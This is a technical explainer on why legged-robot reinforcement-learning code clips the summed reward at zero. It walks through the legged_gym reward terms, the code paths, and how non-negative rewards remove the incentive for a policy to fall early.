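# Clipping the total reward at zero when training walking robots

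## How walking robots are trained with a sum of rewards and penalties

Many programs that train simulated legged robots to walk clip the total reward at zero. At each step of the simulation, the program adds up rewards for following a command, subtracts penalties for rough or wasteful motion, and replaces a negative total with zero. These programs use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Clipping changes only that score, and its effects depend on how training uses the score and what the weights on the rewards and penalties mean.

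### Steps, episodes and returns

Untrained robots fall constantly and need an enormous amount of practice, so engineers do most of the training in simulation and then copy the result to a real machine. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated thousands of copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog, on a single graphics card. They trained a controller for stairs and rough ground in under twenty minutes. They also published their code, and much later work builds on it. *RSL-RL* (Schwarke, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) lists many projects that use the learning library that came out of that code.

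The simulation advances in time steps, fifty per second. At each step the policy, a neural network, takes the robot's sensor readings as input and outputs an action, here a target angle for each joint. A simple feedback controller turns the targets into motor torques, the physics engine simulates the robot's motion for the next fiftieth of a second, and the program computes one number, the reward for that step. An episode is the run of steps between one reset of the robot and the next. In the 2021 set-up, an episode lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps. It ends sooner, which is called early termination, if the robot's body touches the ground or an obstacle, because the program treats this as a crash.

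The policy's goal is a high return, not a high reward at any one step. The return adds up all the rewards still to come and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ, slightly below one:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Rudin and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99. Discounting amounts to ignoring effects that arrive much later than 1/(1 − γ) steps, as Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. Here that is 100 steps, or two seconds. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained an earlier ANYmal controller with a factor of 0.9988, at which a reward loses half its weight after 5.77 seconds. When they used a half-life of about two seconds, performance was nearly the same but the standing posture was less natural.

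A crash ends the episode, so the robot earns no further reward. An episode can also reach its time limit while the robot is still walking. In that case, Rudin and colleagues add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed, and this correction raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 percent.

### How training reinforces an action

That estimate comes from the critic, a second network that predicts the return from a given state. The critic also supplies the yardstick for judging actions. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on, and V(s) is the expected return from s when the policy picks the action as well, then the advantage is

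A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

A positive advantage means the action turned out better than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A step with a negative reward can therefore still raise an action's advantage if the critic predicted something worse.

Nobody knows Q and V exactly, so the program estimates the advantage from the rewards and states it observes. At each step it computes the prediction error δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), which is the reward received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the new state, minus its estimate for the old one. It then adds up the errors from the action onward, multiplying each later one by a further factor of γλ. The parameter λ, 0.95 in the 2021 work, sets how much the estimate relies on the critic rather than on the rewards received. Relying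 more on the critic makes the estimate steadier, but biases it if the critic is wrong.

The algorithm that uses these estimates is nearly always proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO alternates between two phases. First, the program runs the current policy and records every state, action and reward. Then it adjusts the policy to make actions with positive advantage more likely, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error of its predictions. Rudin and colleagues repeated these two phases 1,500 times, collecting 24 steps from each of 4,096 robots each time.

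PPO has its own clip, which applies to the ratio between an action's new probability and its old one and leaves the reward unchanged. It removes any gain from pushing that ratio outside a narrow band, typically 0.8 to 1.2, to keep a single batch from changing the policy too much. On seven simulated control tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clip and −0.39 with no limit on policy changes, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1.

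Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026), in *Bridging the Gap*, call PPO the de facto standard for legged robots. They also modified another algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, until it matched PPO's returns using unaltered reward functions that engineers had written for PPO. These reward functions therefore work with more than one algorithm.

### Nine terms and their weights

Rudin and colleagues use a weighted sum of nine terms as the reward. Most later rewards for walking are variations on it.

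| Term | What the program computes at each step | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear velocity tracking | exp(−error²/0.25), for the error in forward and sideways velocity | 1 |
| Angular velocity tracking | the same function of the error in turning rate | 0.5 |
| Vertical velocity | minus the squared up-and-down speed of the body | 4 |
| Roll and pitch | minus the squared rate at which the body tips | 0.05 |
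| Joint motion | minus the squared joint accelerations and velocities | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | minus the squared torques | 0.00002 |
| Action rate | minus the squared rate of change of the joint targets | 0.25 |
| Collisions | minus the number of knee, shank and similar contacts | 0.001 |
| Feet air time | time each foot spent in the air, less half a second | 2 |

The program also multiplies the weights of all nine terms by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds. The figures below exclude this factor unless otherwise noted.

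The first two terms reward the robot for doing its task, and the next six are penalties. The last term rewards long steps, but it is negative when a foot lands after less than half a second in the air. According to *Case Study*, an online walkthrough of the published code, each leg contributes to this term only when its foot touches down.

A term with a small weight can still have a large effect on the total reward. Squared torques, summed over twelve joints, run into the thousands, while a squared vertical speed is usually a small fraction of one, so the weights have to compensate for the difference in units. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) makes the general point that the scale of each objective affects the compromise a weighted sum produces.

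The template is still in use. For ANYmal, Sabatini and colleagues keep the weights of 1 and 0.5 on the two tracking terms and 0.05 on roll and pitch, but they halve the weights on vertical velocity and torque and raise the weight on unwanted contacts from 0.001 to 1. *Shape Your Body* (2026), a work on designing robot bodies, uses a reward with 23 terms, the same exponential tracking function and a clip at zero. In *PROOF*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a quadruped to cross gaps and narrow beams using a reward for velocity tracking, penalties on rough and wasteful motion, and a few extra terms for the obstacles. They loosened the tracking term on those obstacles because a robot must briefly exceed its commanded speed to jump.

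### Why tracking alone is not enough

Simulated motors don't overheat and simulated feet don't wear out, so a policy rewarded only for velocity could shake its joints, slam its feet and drag a leg without penalty, as long as the body moved at the right speed. Hwangbo and colleagues observed that low penalties on torque and joint velocity give unnatural motions, and they doubted that many policies from simulation-only research would work on physical systems.

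Penalties are a large part of what makes a policy usable on a real robot. When Rudin and colleagues ran their policy on the real ANYmal, they sent the network's joint targets directly to the motors, without extra filtering or any check that the motion stayed within limits. They first had to tune the weights on the rewards and penalties, because untuned policies often dragged a leg or held the body at an odd height.

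Other groups give more specific reasons for their penalties. In *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Aractingi, Léziart and colleagues penalise power loss for safety and to save energy, abrupt changes in joint targets to avoid vibration and jitter, and sideways movement of a planted foot to stop slipping. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) has one penalty for dragging the feet along the ground, which can damage them, and another for thighs and calves that would graze the edges of stairs. Its energy term uses the absolute value of mechanical work because, with signed work, a policy could learn to earn positive reward from errors in the simulated contacts.

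Nearly all of these penalties oppose the task to some degree, since a robot cannot walk without torque and joint motion. A policy trained to track a velocity therefore has to compromise between the task reward and the penalties at every step. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) contrasts this with a task in which the robot earns its task reward only at the end of an episode, for being near a target location, so reducing the penalties along the way does not counteract that reward.

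### A task reward with a ceiling, a penalty without one

The tracking function exp(−error²/0.25) equals 1 when the robot moves exactly as commanded. It falls to 0.78 at an error of 0.25 m/s, 0.37 at 0.5 m/s and 0.02 at 1 m/s, but is never negative. With weights of 1 and 0.5, the two tracking terms add up to at most 1.5. Multiplied by the time step, this is 0.03 per step, or 30 over a full episode before discounting. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* instead subtracts the absolute errors from the commanded speed, which gives a negative value when the errors exceed that speed.

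It helps to split the sum in two. Let T, the task reward, be the total of the positive terms at one step: the tracking terms, and the air-time term when it is positive. Let P, the penalty, be the total cost of everything else, written as a positive number. The net reward is then

X = T − P.

Aractingi and colleagues write their reward in exactly this form, as one tracking term minus the sum of the penalties.

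T is bounded in practice, but P is not, because most of its terms are squared. A robot that walks fairly well might miss its commanded velocity by 0.25 m/s and its turning rate by 0.2 rad/s, bob at 0.1 m/s, tip at 0.5 rad/s and use 10 newton-metres at each of twelve joints. Counting only tracking, bobbing, tipping and torque, T is about 1.20 and P about 0.08, so X is 1.13. A robot early in training that is falling over might have errors of 1 m/s and 1 rad/s, a vertical speed of 0.6 m/s, a tipping rate of 3 rad/s and 30 newton-metres per joint. T then drops to 0.03 and P rises to 2.11, so X is −2.08. Vertical speed accounts for most of that penalty, and at 0.61 m/s it would cancel a perfect tracking score by itself.

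### One exchange rate everywhere

Before any clipping, the total reward X is the weighted sum of the terms. LeggedGym-Ex is related to the 2021 program, and its documentation page *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows a loop that calls each reward function, multiplies the result by its weight and adds it to a running total. An optional last line clips the total.

Linearity has a consequence that is easy to overlook. Suppose term i changes by Δfᵢ and term j by Δfⱼ. The total stays the same exactly when

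wᵢΔfᵢ + wⱼΔfⱼ = 0, that is, when Δfⱼ/Δfᵢ = −wᵢ/wⱼ.

The ratio of two terms' weights sets the trade-off between them, and it stays the same whether the robot is walking on flat ground or stumbling down a staircase. In the 2021 table, one unit of squared vertical speed is penalized as much as 80 units of squared tipping rate (4 divided by 0.05) or 200,000 units of squared torque. With the change in the contact weight, a perfect score for linear velocity went from offsetting a thousand collisions in 2021 to offsetting one under the weights of Sabatini and colleagues.

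The constant rate applies to the terms, not to the physical quantities inside them. Because the vertical-velocity term squares the velocity, going from 0 to 0.1 m/s adds 0.04 to the penalty, while going from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s adds 0.44. An engineer can penalize large motions disproportionately through a term's formula. The weights only set how much each term counts relative to the others.

The weights set the same trade-offs between terms in the discounted return as in the reward at each step, because the return is itself a sum. A policy's expected return is the weighted sum of nine discounted totals, one for each term. A lower torque penalty in one part of an episode can offset a higher one in another, at a rate that depends only on the discount. Multiplying all nine weights by the same positive number does not change the ranking of policies. Hwangbo and colleagues relied on this when they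 fixed the penalty for a crash at 1 and tuned the other penalties relative to it, reasoning that only the ratios matter for final performance.

Even a plain weighted sum of rewards and penalties cannot express every preference. A compromise between the terms is optimal if no term can improve without another getting worse. When the set of achievable compromises is convex, each optimal one can be found with some choice of weights. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* points out that when the set is not convex, no choice of weights will find some of the optimal compromises.

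Choosing the weights is hard because penalties large enough to produce gentle motion can also stop a robot from learning to walk. The policy may learn to stand still, which Hwangbo and colleagues describe as a good local minimum when motion is heavily penalized. It may also learn to fall early, because a fall ends a run of negative rewards. Clipping the total reward at zero removes that incentive.

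## How the clip is computed and which training code uses it

The clip is one line in a routine that runs at every time step. Rudin and colleagues published their training code as legged_gym, and LeggedGym-Ex is a later extension that keeps the package name. The default settings in LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot_config.py* match the 2021 work in the number of robots, steps and updates, and in the discount factor.

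### The reward routine, line by line

In outline, LeggedGym-Ex computes the reward like this:

```
once, before training:
    drop every term whose weight is zero
    multiply each remaining weight by the time step

at every step, for each robot:
    total = 0
    for each term except termination:
        value = weight × term
        total = total + value
        log[term] = log[term] + value
    if only_positive_rewards is on:
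        total = max(total, 0)
    if the episode ends in failure:
        total = total + termination penalty
```

Multiplying by the time step keeps the reward for an episode roughly the same if an engineer changes the step length. Halving the step doubles the number of rewards and halves each one. The factor doesn't affect when the clip applies, because max(0, 0.02X) = 0.02 · max(0, X).

The program finds the terms by name. If an engineer writes a function called `_reward_torques` and gives `torques` a nonzero weight, the loop includes it. The clip therefore applies automatically to every new penalty except a term called `termination`, which the set-up code leaves out of the loop.

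The total reward is a list with one number per robot, and the program clips each number separately, so one robot's positive total cannot offset another's negative total. The program also clips the totals at each time step before they are summed over time, so a good step cannot offset a bad one.

The code listing in the guide to custom rewards ends with the clip, but LeggedGym-Ex's *legged_robot.py*, the reference page for the same part of the program, also lists a termination penalty added after clipping. According to that page, the program checks whether the robot has failed, computes the reward, and then resets the robot, so a crashing robot still gets a reward for its last step. By default, LeggedGym-Ex resets the robot only after a failure has lasted a tenth of a second. Until then, the robot continues to collect rewards, and the clip keeps them from going below zero.

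The flag `only_positive_rewards` controls the clip and is on by default. The default weight of the termination penalty is zero, so the last operation adds nothing unless an engineer changes the weight. Configurations for particular robots inherit both settings. The guide's example of a new robot sets a few weights but not the flag, so it uses the clip by default.

The documentation describes the flag as "Whether to only use positive rewards" and gives no reason for it. The name is a little misleading, because individual terms can still be negative, the total can be zero, and a termination penalty can push the final reward below zero even with the flag on. The guide suggests a weight between −1 and −10 for that penalty. The set-up code multiplies this weight by the time step too, so at 0.02 seconds per step a crash subtracts between 0.02 and 0.2. Under the 2021 weights, perfect tracking adds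 0.03 per step, so the largest suggested penalty cancels the reward from about seven steps of perfect tracking.

Four other settings in the same configuration file have "clip" in their names, but none of them affects the reward. Two limit the sensor readings and the actions to between −100 and 100, and two belong to PPO.

### A function with two regions

Leaving out the time step and any termination penalty, the clipped reward is

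r = T − P, if P < T
r = 0, if P ≥ T

where T is the task reward and P is the penalty. The second line covers the zero region, the states and actions whose penalty is at least as large as their task reward. The same function can also take the form

r = (T − P) + max(0, P − T).

The last part is the shortfall, the amount by which the penalty exceeds the task reward. Clipping adds back exactly this amount.

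In the earlier example, the robot that walks fairly well has a net reward of 1.13, which the clip doesn't change. The robot that is falling over has a net reward of −2.08, so its shortfall is 2.08 and its clipped reward is zero. Halving its torque at every joint would raise its net reward to about −1.92, but its clipped reward would still be zero.

Both formulas give zero where P equals T, so the reward is continuous there, but its slope changes abruptly. When the total is positive, extra penalty lowers the reward by the same amount until the reward reaches zero. When the total is negative, extra penalty has no effect, and extra task reward has none unless it lifts the total above zero. The abrupt change in slope causes no numerical trouble for PPO, which uses the reward values but never differentiates the reward function.

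The lower a robot's task reward, the less penalty it takes to bring its total reward to zero. Under the 2021 weights and with no other penalties, a robot with perfect tracking reaches zero at a vertical speed of 0.61 m/s, while a robot with a task reward of 0.5 reaches it at 0.35 m/s.

Clipping a single reward term changes only that term. For example, one of the sample rewards in the LeggedGym-Ex guide divides forward speed by power use and replaces negative results with zero, so that walking backwards efficiently earns nothing. The torque penalty next to it counts as much as before. Clipping the total, however, makes the effect of each term depend on the sum of the others.

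### The 2021 paper leaves out the clip

Rudin and colleagues describe the reward only as a weighted sum. They do not mention a clip, and none of their nine terms is a termination penalty.

The omission is easy to miss because the paper is detailed elsewhere. It has a section on how to treat episodes that reach their time limit, a step-by-step procedure for adjusting the learning rate, and a table of the noise added to each sensor reading. But someone who rebuilt the reward from the paper's description would get a different objective. The falling robot would receive −0.042 per step, after multiplying by the time step, while the code with its default setting gives zero. If the robot took a second to fall, the difference would add up to about 2.1.

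The missing line also makes the paper's results harder to interpret. Rudin and colleagues compare the performance of different numbers of robots and batch sizes by total reward per episode, but they do not specify whether this is the total before or after clipping. The two totals are probably close for a policy that already walks well, since few of its steps should have a negative net reward, but they can differ greatly for an untrained policy.

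Later work has inherited the same shorthand. *SayTap* (2023), a system for controlling a four-legged robot with language, bases its reward on the one in legged_gym. Its appendix gives the total as a sum of eight weighted terms:

J = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₈r₈.

A reader can't tell from a formula like this whether the program clips the sum afterwards. To find out which objective a policy was trained on, they need the code and the value of the flag.

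### Why the logged terms do not add up to the reward

Engineers usually follow training by watching one curve for each reward term. LeggedGym-Ex records the values for these curves inside the loop, before the clip. It keeps a running sum of each weighted term for each robot. When robots reset, it averages their sums and divides by the maximum episode length, 20 seconds. But PPO receives the total reward after the clip.

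Adding up all the curves therefore gives the net reward, not the clipped reward. Without a termination penalty, the difference over an episode is

sum of clipped rewards − sum of logged terms = sum of shortfalls.

Suppose a robot walks for eight seconds with a net reward of 1.13 per step, then stumbles for one second at −2.08 per step and crashes. After multiplying by the time step, walking adds 9.04 and stumbling subtracts 2.08, so the logged terms add up to 6.96. PPO received a total of 9.04 because the clip set the negative rewards to zero. Dividing by 20 seconds gives 0.35 for the logged total and 0.45 for the objective.

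The gap is widest at the start of training. If a robot only stumbles for a second, its logged terms add up to −2.08, while its clipped rewards add up to zero. If the policy then learns to stumble more gently, the penalty curves improve even though the rewards used for training have not changed. A shrinking torque penalty on the curve therefore does not show by itself that the torque weight caused the improvement.

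Logging the nine reward terms before clipping makes sense because there is no unique way to divide a clipped total of zero among them. The unclipped curves also record rough motion that the clipped reward hides. They don't show how often the clip applies, so an engineer would have to count those steps separately.

A debugging function in the LeggedGym-Ex guide prints the average of each reward term before weighting, then the average total reward after clipping. The printed terms don't add up to the printed total, both because they are unweighted and because the total is clipped.

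### Where the practice appears

NVIDIA's training code for ANYmal on rough terrain has the same clip. It is one of the example tasks for Isaac Gym, the simulator that Rudin and colleagues used. Rofunc, a library for robot learning, includes a copy. The code adds up 13 reward terms and replaces a negative total with zero. The clip is always on because there is no flag to disable it. After the clip, the code adds a termination penalty if the episode ended for any reason other than the time limit. Finally, it logs the individual terms, which the clip does not change.

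Both programs use the same exponential tracking function with the same constant, and both compare the time a foot spends in the air with half a second. Rudin and Hoeller had ties to both projects, since they worked at NVIDIA as well as ETH Zurich and co-wrote the 2021 paper on Isaac Gym. The copyright notice on the NVIDIA task covers 2018 to 2023, which does not show which program had the clip first.

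The practice spread from legged_gym to other robots and simulators. LeggedGym-Ex runs on three simulators and has the clip in a base class shared by the code for the four-legged Go2 and the humanoid G1. *Shape Your Body* still used the clip in 2026, on a reward with 23 terms.

*MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) describes the clip explicitly, which the 2021 paper does not. Its appendix on locomotion defines the total reward as a weighted sum and says that, for both quadrupeds and humanoids, this sum is clipped to keep it from going negative. The framework trains robots in a different physics engine, MuJoCo, and the paper cites Rudin and colleagues as a model for the task of following velocity commands. The team ran the resulting policies for this task on a real Unitree Go1, a quadruped, and on three humanoids.

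UniLab, another training framework, clips the total reward in its code for teaching the Go2 to stand on its hind legs. Some names and comments in this code refer to "playground", which suggests that it was modeled on Zakka and colleagues' framework. The routine adds up the weighted terms, multiplies the sum by the time step and limits the result to between 0 and 10,000. The upper limit has no effect on rewards of the size in the 2021 table. The program logs the terms before it multiplies by the time step, so the logged curves have a different scale from the reward and don't show the clip.

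Not every current framework clips the total reward. According to *Rewards*, a page in the documentation of mjlab, a newer framework that also uses MuJoCo, the weighted sum of all terms goes directly to the learning algorithm. The page describes no clip and no flag for one. The logged terms therefore add up to the reward, apart from a division by the length of the episode. mjlab also offers a reward for each step the robot survives and a penalty for failure.

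mjlab took over the design of Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's current framework, in which users assemble a reward from ready-made terms. It is therefore likely that Isaac Lab also uses a plain sum. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards* does not settle the question, because it defines the terms and leaves the adding up to another part of the program. One of its terms counts the reasons for which an episode ended, not including time limits. A robot that fails in two ways at the same step can therefore get twice the penalty.

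| Program | Clip on the total | Place of the termination penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeggedGym-Ex | on by default, with a flag to turn it off | after the clip |
| NVIDIA's ANYmal task, as copied in Rofunc | always on | after the clip |
| MuJoCo Playground, as described by Zakka and colleagues | on | in the sum, before the clip |
| UniLab, hind-leg task | always on | in the sum, before the clip |
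| mjlab | none in the documentation | in the sum |
| Isaac Lab | probably none | in the sum, if there is no clip |

### A termination penalty before or after the clip

The last column of the table matters more than it might seem. Let c be the size of the termination penalty, after multiplying by the time step. On the step at which the robot crashes, the two orders give

penalty after the clip: r = max(0, X) − c
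penalty before the clip: r = max(0, X − c).

Here X is the net reward from all the other terms. For example, the falling robot has a net reward of −0.042 per step, and the largest termination penalty that the LeggedGym-Ex guide suggests comes to 0.2. If the program adds the penalty after the clip, the robot gets −0.2 for the crash. If the program adds it before the clip, the robot gets zero, as it would without any termination penalty.

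A termination penalty inside the clipped sum can at most cancel the positive reward of a single step, which is 0.03 for perfect tracking under the 2021 weights. Raising the penalty past that point changes nothing, so a weight of −1,000 has the same effect as a weight of −10. Zakka and colleagues list a termination penalty among the terms of their sum, and UniLab's code also has a termination term inside the clip. In both designs, a robot that falls mainly loses the reward it would have earned by staying on its feet.

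## Why a floor at zero removes the incentive to fall

A fall ends the episode and cuts off every reward that would have followed. Falling therefore reduces the reward the robot collects over the episode if those later rewards are positive, and increases it if they are negative.

### When falling pays

Take a robot whose net reward is −0.01 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. If it stays on its feet forever, its return is

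−0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = −0.01/(1 − 0.99) = −1.

If the robot falls now, it collects no more reward, so its return is 0, which is 1 higher than if it stays up and receives −0.01 at each step. With the clip, the reward at each step is max(0, −0.01) = 0, so staying up and falling both have a return of 0.

Falls take time, and the robot collects penalties on the way down. The falling robot in the earlier example has a net reward of −0.042 per step. Over half a second, or 25 steps, this adds up to −0.93 after discounting, which is slightly better than −1. Over a slower fall of a full second, it adds up to −1.66. An untrained policy that can do little except fall may therefore learn to hit the ground sooner.

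A fall ends the episode, so the return has no more terms and the value after a fall is zero without any code setting it. As a result, adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best, although multiplying every reward by a positive constant cannot. If episodes never ended, an extra 0.02 per step would add 2 to every return and would not change the ranking of policies, but when falls end episodes, only robots that are still standing collect the extra reward.

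*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for an idealized agent that knows its environment and maximizes expected reward. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes an action that leads to certain death whenever one is available. If all rewards are at least zero, it avoids such actions, as long as some action has a nonzero value. Shifting the range of rewards from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore changes death from the worst outcome for the agent to the best.

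An engineer could remove the incentive to fall by letting the episode continue after a fall, but that creates other problems. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a robot that walks perfectly for ten seconds, then thrashes on the ground for the rest of the episode and accumulates penalties for wasted energy. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded motions, adds that the early training data would consist mostly of characters struggling in vain on the ground.

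Ending the episode when the robot falls is sensible, but it combines badly with negative rewards. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must balance upright. Early termination removed some false optima, which are strategies that small changes cannot improve even though better strategies exist. But when rewards could be negative, it also created new false optima in which the controller did well by ending the episode quickly. According to the paper, earlier literature had not emphasized this danger enough.

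### Non-negative rewards give non-negative values

Suppose every reward is at least zero. Whatever state the robot is in and whatever the policy does next, the return is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ≥ 0,

because each term is a non-negative reward multiplied by a positive number. The value V(s) is an average of such returns, so it is at least zero too. Now compare two actions that earn the same reward r at this step. One ends the episode and the other leads to a new state s′:

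Q(end) = r
Q(continue) = r + γV(s′) ≥ r.

Ending the episode is therefore never strictly better than continuing. This holds for any robot, terrain or policy, including an untrained network. The total reward must be non-negative at every step, however, so clipping a few individual terms would not be enough.

The proof compares actions with equal immediate rewards. A lunge that earns more now but ends in a fall can still beat a cautious step if the extra reward exceeds γV(s′). *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes an extreme case with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The policy received the remaining time as an input, and rewards after the time limit did not count. It learned to throw the robot forward just before the end, in what the paper calls a "photo finish", because there was almost no future reward left to lose by falling. Clipping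 removes the gain from the fall itself, but a policy can still learn risky movements that earn enough extra reward before the fall.

*An Adaptable Approach to Learn Realistic Legged Locomotion without Examples* (2021) keeps the reward from going negative without a clip, by multiplying a survival factor and an energy factor that are never negative themselves. The stated purpose is to encourage longer survival.

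### Ties in the zero region

Continuing and ending the episode have the same value when V(s′) = 0, meaning the policy has no chance of a positive reward from s′ onward. A policy that stays in the zero region gets a return of zero whether it walks badly forever, walks even worse or falls over. Martin and colleagues exclude such cases from their theorems, reasoning that the agent then has no interesting decision to make. These cases matter in robot training because an untrained policy can spend much of its time in the zero region, where no difference in reward steers it away from falling.

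When falling and surviving would otherwise be worth the same, any chance of a positive reward makes surviving the better option. Suppose a stumbling robot can either fall within half a second or spend a full second trying to regain its balance. If it recovers, it walks on and earns 0.0226 per step, the reward of the robot that walks fairly well. Those future rewards are worth 2.26 at the moment of recovery, or 1.37 when discounted back to the start of the struggle. If it fails, it falls at the end of the second.

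With the clip, trying to regain balance does not lower the return, so it is better than the quick fall however small the chance of success. Without the clip, trying lowers the return by 1.66 and the quick fall lowers it by 0.93, so trying is better only if it succeeds more than about 53 percent of the time. An untrained policy is unlikely to recover that often.

A policy can often get a positive total reward just by keeping the robot upright. Under the 2021 weights, a robot that stands still when commanded to walk straight ahead at 0.5 m/s gets a task reward of 0.87, and standing takes little torque. For faster commands, standing still gets less, but the turning-rate term still contributes about 0.5 if the command includes no turn.

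### A termination penalty breaks the tie

An engineer can also break the tie directly, by subtracting a termination penalty c after the clip. Inside the clipped sum, the penalty would have no effect in the zero region. In the zero region, a robot that crashes N steps from now has a return of −γᴺc. With c = 0.2, the largest value that the LeggedGym-Ex guide suggests, the return depends on the time of the crash as follows:

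| Time of the crash | Return |
| --- | --- |
| now | −0.20 |
| in 1 second | −0.12 |
| in 2 seconds | −0.07 |
| never | 0 |

Each postponement helps, and never falling is best. The earlier proof carries over with a small change. The future now contains at most one negative reward, and if the robot doesn't crash at this step, that reward comes at least one step later. So

Q(end) = r − c
Q(continue) ≥ r − γc,

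and continuing is strictly better by at least (1 − γ)c, or 0.002 in this example. *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* notes the same effect of discounting on ordinary penalties: a policy does better by pushing them as far into the future as possible. For a penalty on crashing, the delay is useful, since a robot usually postpones a fall by keeping its balance, which gives it more time to find a positive reward.

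Any positive c breaks a tie, though noise in training may hide the effect of a very small one. Without the clip, the penalty has to outweigh all the negative rewards that a crash avoids. For the robot with −0.01 per step, falling would still score higher with a penalty of 0.2, at −0.2 against −1. The penalty would have to exceed 1, which at 0.02 seconds per step means a weight more negative than −50. An engineer who raised the other penalties would have to raise this one too.

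### Time limits are not falls

A robot that reaches its time limit has not failed, but the program resets it anyway so that it keeps exploring new movements and terrain. If the program treated this reset as a fall, the critic would learn that good walking can become worthless at any moment. Pardo and colleagues give a rule that avoids the mistake. When the critic learns from a single step, its target should be

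y = r, if the robot fell
y = r + γV(s′), otherwise, including at the time limit.

The second line is called bootstrapping, the correction that Rudin and colleagues apply. They point out that the critic can predict a fall from the robot's state but not a time-out, because the network does not receive the episode time.

Walking at a reward of 0.0226 per step is worth 2.26. If time-outs counted as falls, a robot that never fell would still meet an ending about once in 1,000 steps, apparently at random, and the estimated value would drop to roughly 0.0226/(1 − 0.99 × 0.999), or about 2.06. A termination penalty that also applied to time-outs would increase this error, because it would punish the robots that had walked the longest.

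Pardo and colleagues used bootstrapping to train Hopper on episodes of only 200 steps, and it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats distinguishing true endings from time limits as standard practice.

### The opposite bias

If every reward is at least zero, a robot can increase its total reward by staying alive, even when it does nothing useful. Researchers in imitation learning encountered this problem before the 2021 walking code appeared. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a movement came from an expert rather than from the policy, and the policy gets a higher reward when D is higher. Two common choices of reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive.

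*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) showed how much the sign of the reward matters by fixing the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every movement instead of training it. The first formula then gave Hopper the same positive reward at each step, whatever it did. Without any demonstrations, the policy still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score. It had learned to stay up because that was the only way to collect more reward. Good results on such a task are therefore weak evidence that the reward describes good movement.

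The same formula failed on tasks that a robot should finish quickly. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example in which an expert goes from a first state to a second and then to a goal, where the episode ends. A policy can instead step back from the second state to the first and repeat the first move before going to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, the direct route earns more reward only if the reward for the first move is below about 2 percent of the reward for reaching the goal. With a fully trained discriminator, the ratio is 63 percent, so the policy earns more by taking the detour. On a simulated robot arm, the policy completely failed to match the expert, even with 600 demonstrations.

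Mostly negative rewards caused the opposite problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily recognizes the policy's clumsy movements and scores them below zero. Kostrikov and colleagues found that policies commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. To correct this, they learned a reward for the state after the episode ends instead of setting that reward to zero. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems survival bias and termination bias, and argues that this correction can hinder learning when a task has several endings and only some count as success.

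Clipping a walking reward replaces termination bias with survival bias. With a command of 0.5 m/s, standing still earns about 0.017 per step, for a discounted return of 1.7. Walking earns 0.0226 per step, but its return is lower than that of standing if the robot falls more often than about once every six seconds. Both rewards are positive before clipping, so this preference for standing exists without the clip. Clipping extends the survival bias to motion so rough that its net reward would otherwise be negative.

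Current systems still show this caution. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that policies trained from scratch on stepping stones and balance beams tend to halt in front of the obstacle to avoid falling. An alive bonus, which *HuMBLE* (2026) uses to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive, can have the same effect. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) found that when the bonus was too large, the character balanced and never stepped forward.

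### No preference for stopping

Sometimes an engineer would want the robot to give up. For example, it might have wedged a foot under a stair and be straining its motors, at a net reward of −0.042 per time step. Without the clip, continuing forever is worth −4.2 and stopping is worth 0, so the objective favours stopping. With the clip, both are worth 0, and any chance of getting free makes continuing better. If stopping counts as a failure, a termination penalty discourages it further.

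Clipping keeps the value of continuing from falling below zero, so the objective cannot rank stopping, which is worth zero, above continuing to damage the robot. Heavier penalties don't change this, because the clipped return would still be zero. The damage has no consequences in simulation, but on a real robot the decision to cut the power must be based on something other than this reward.

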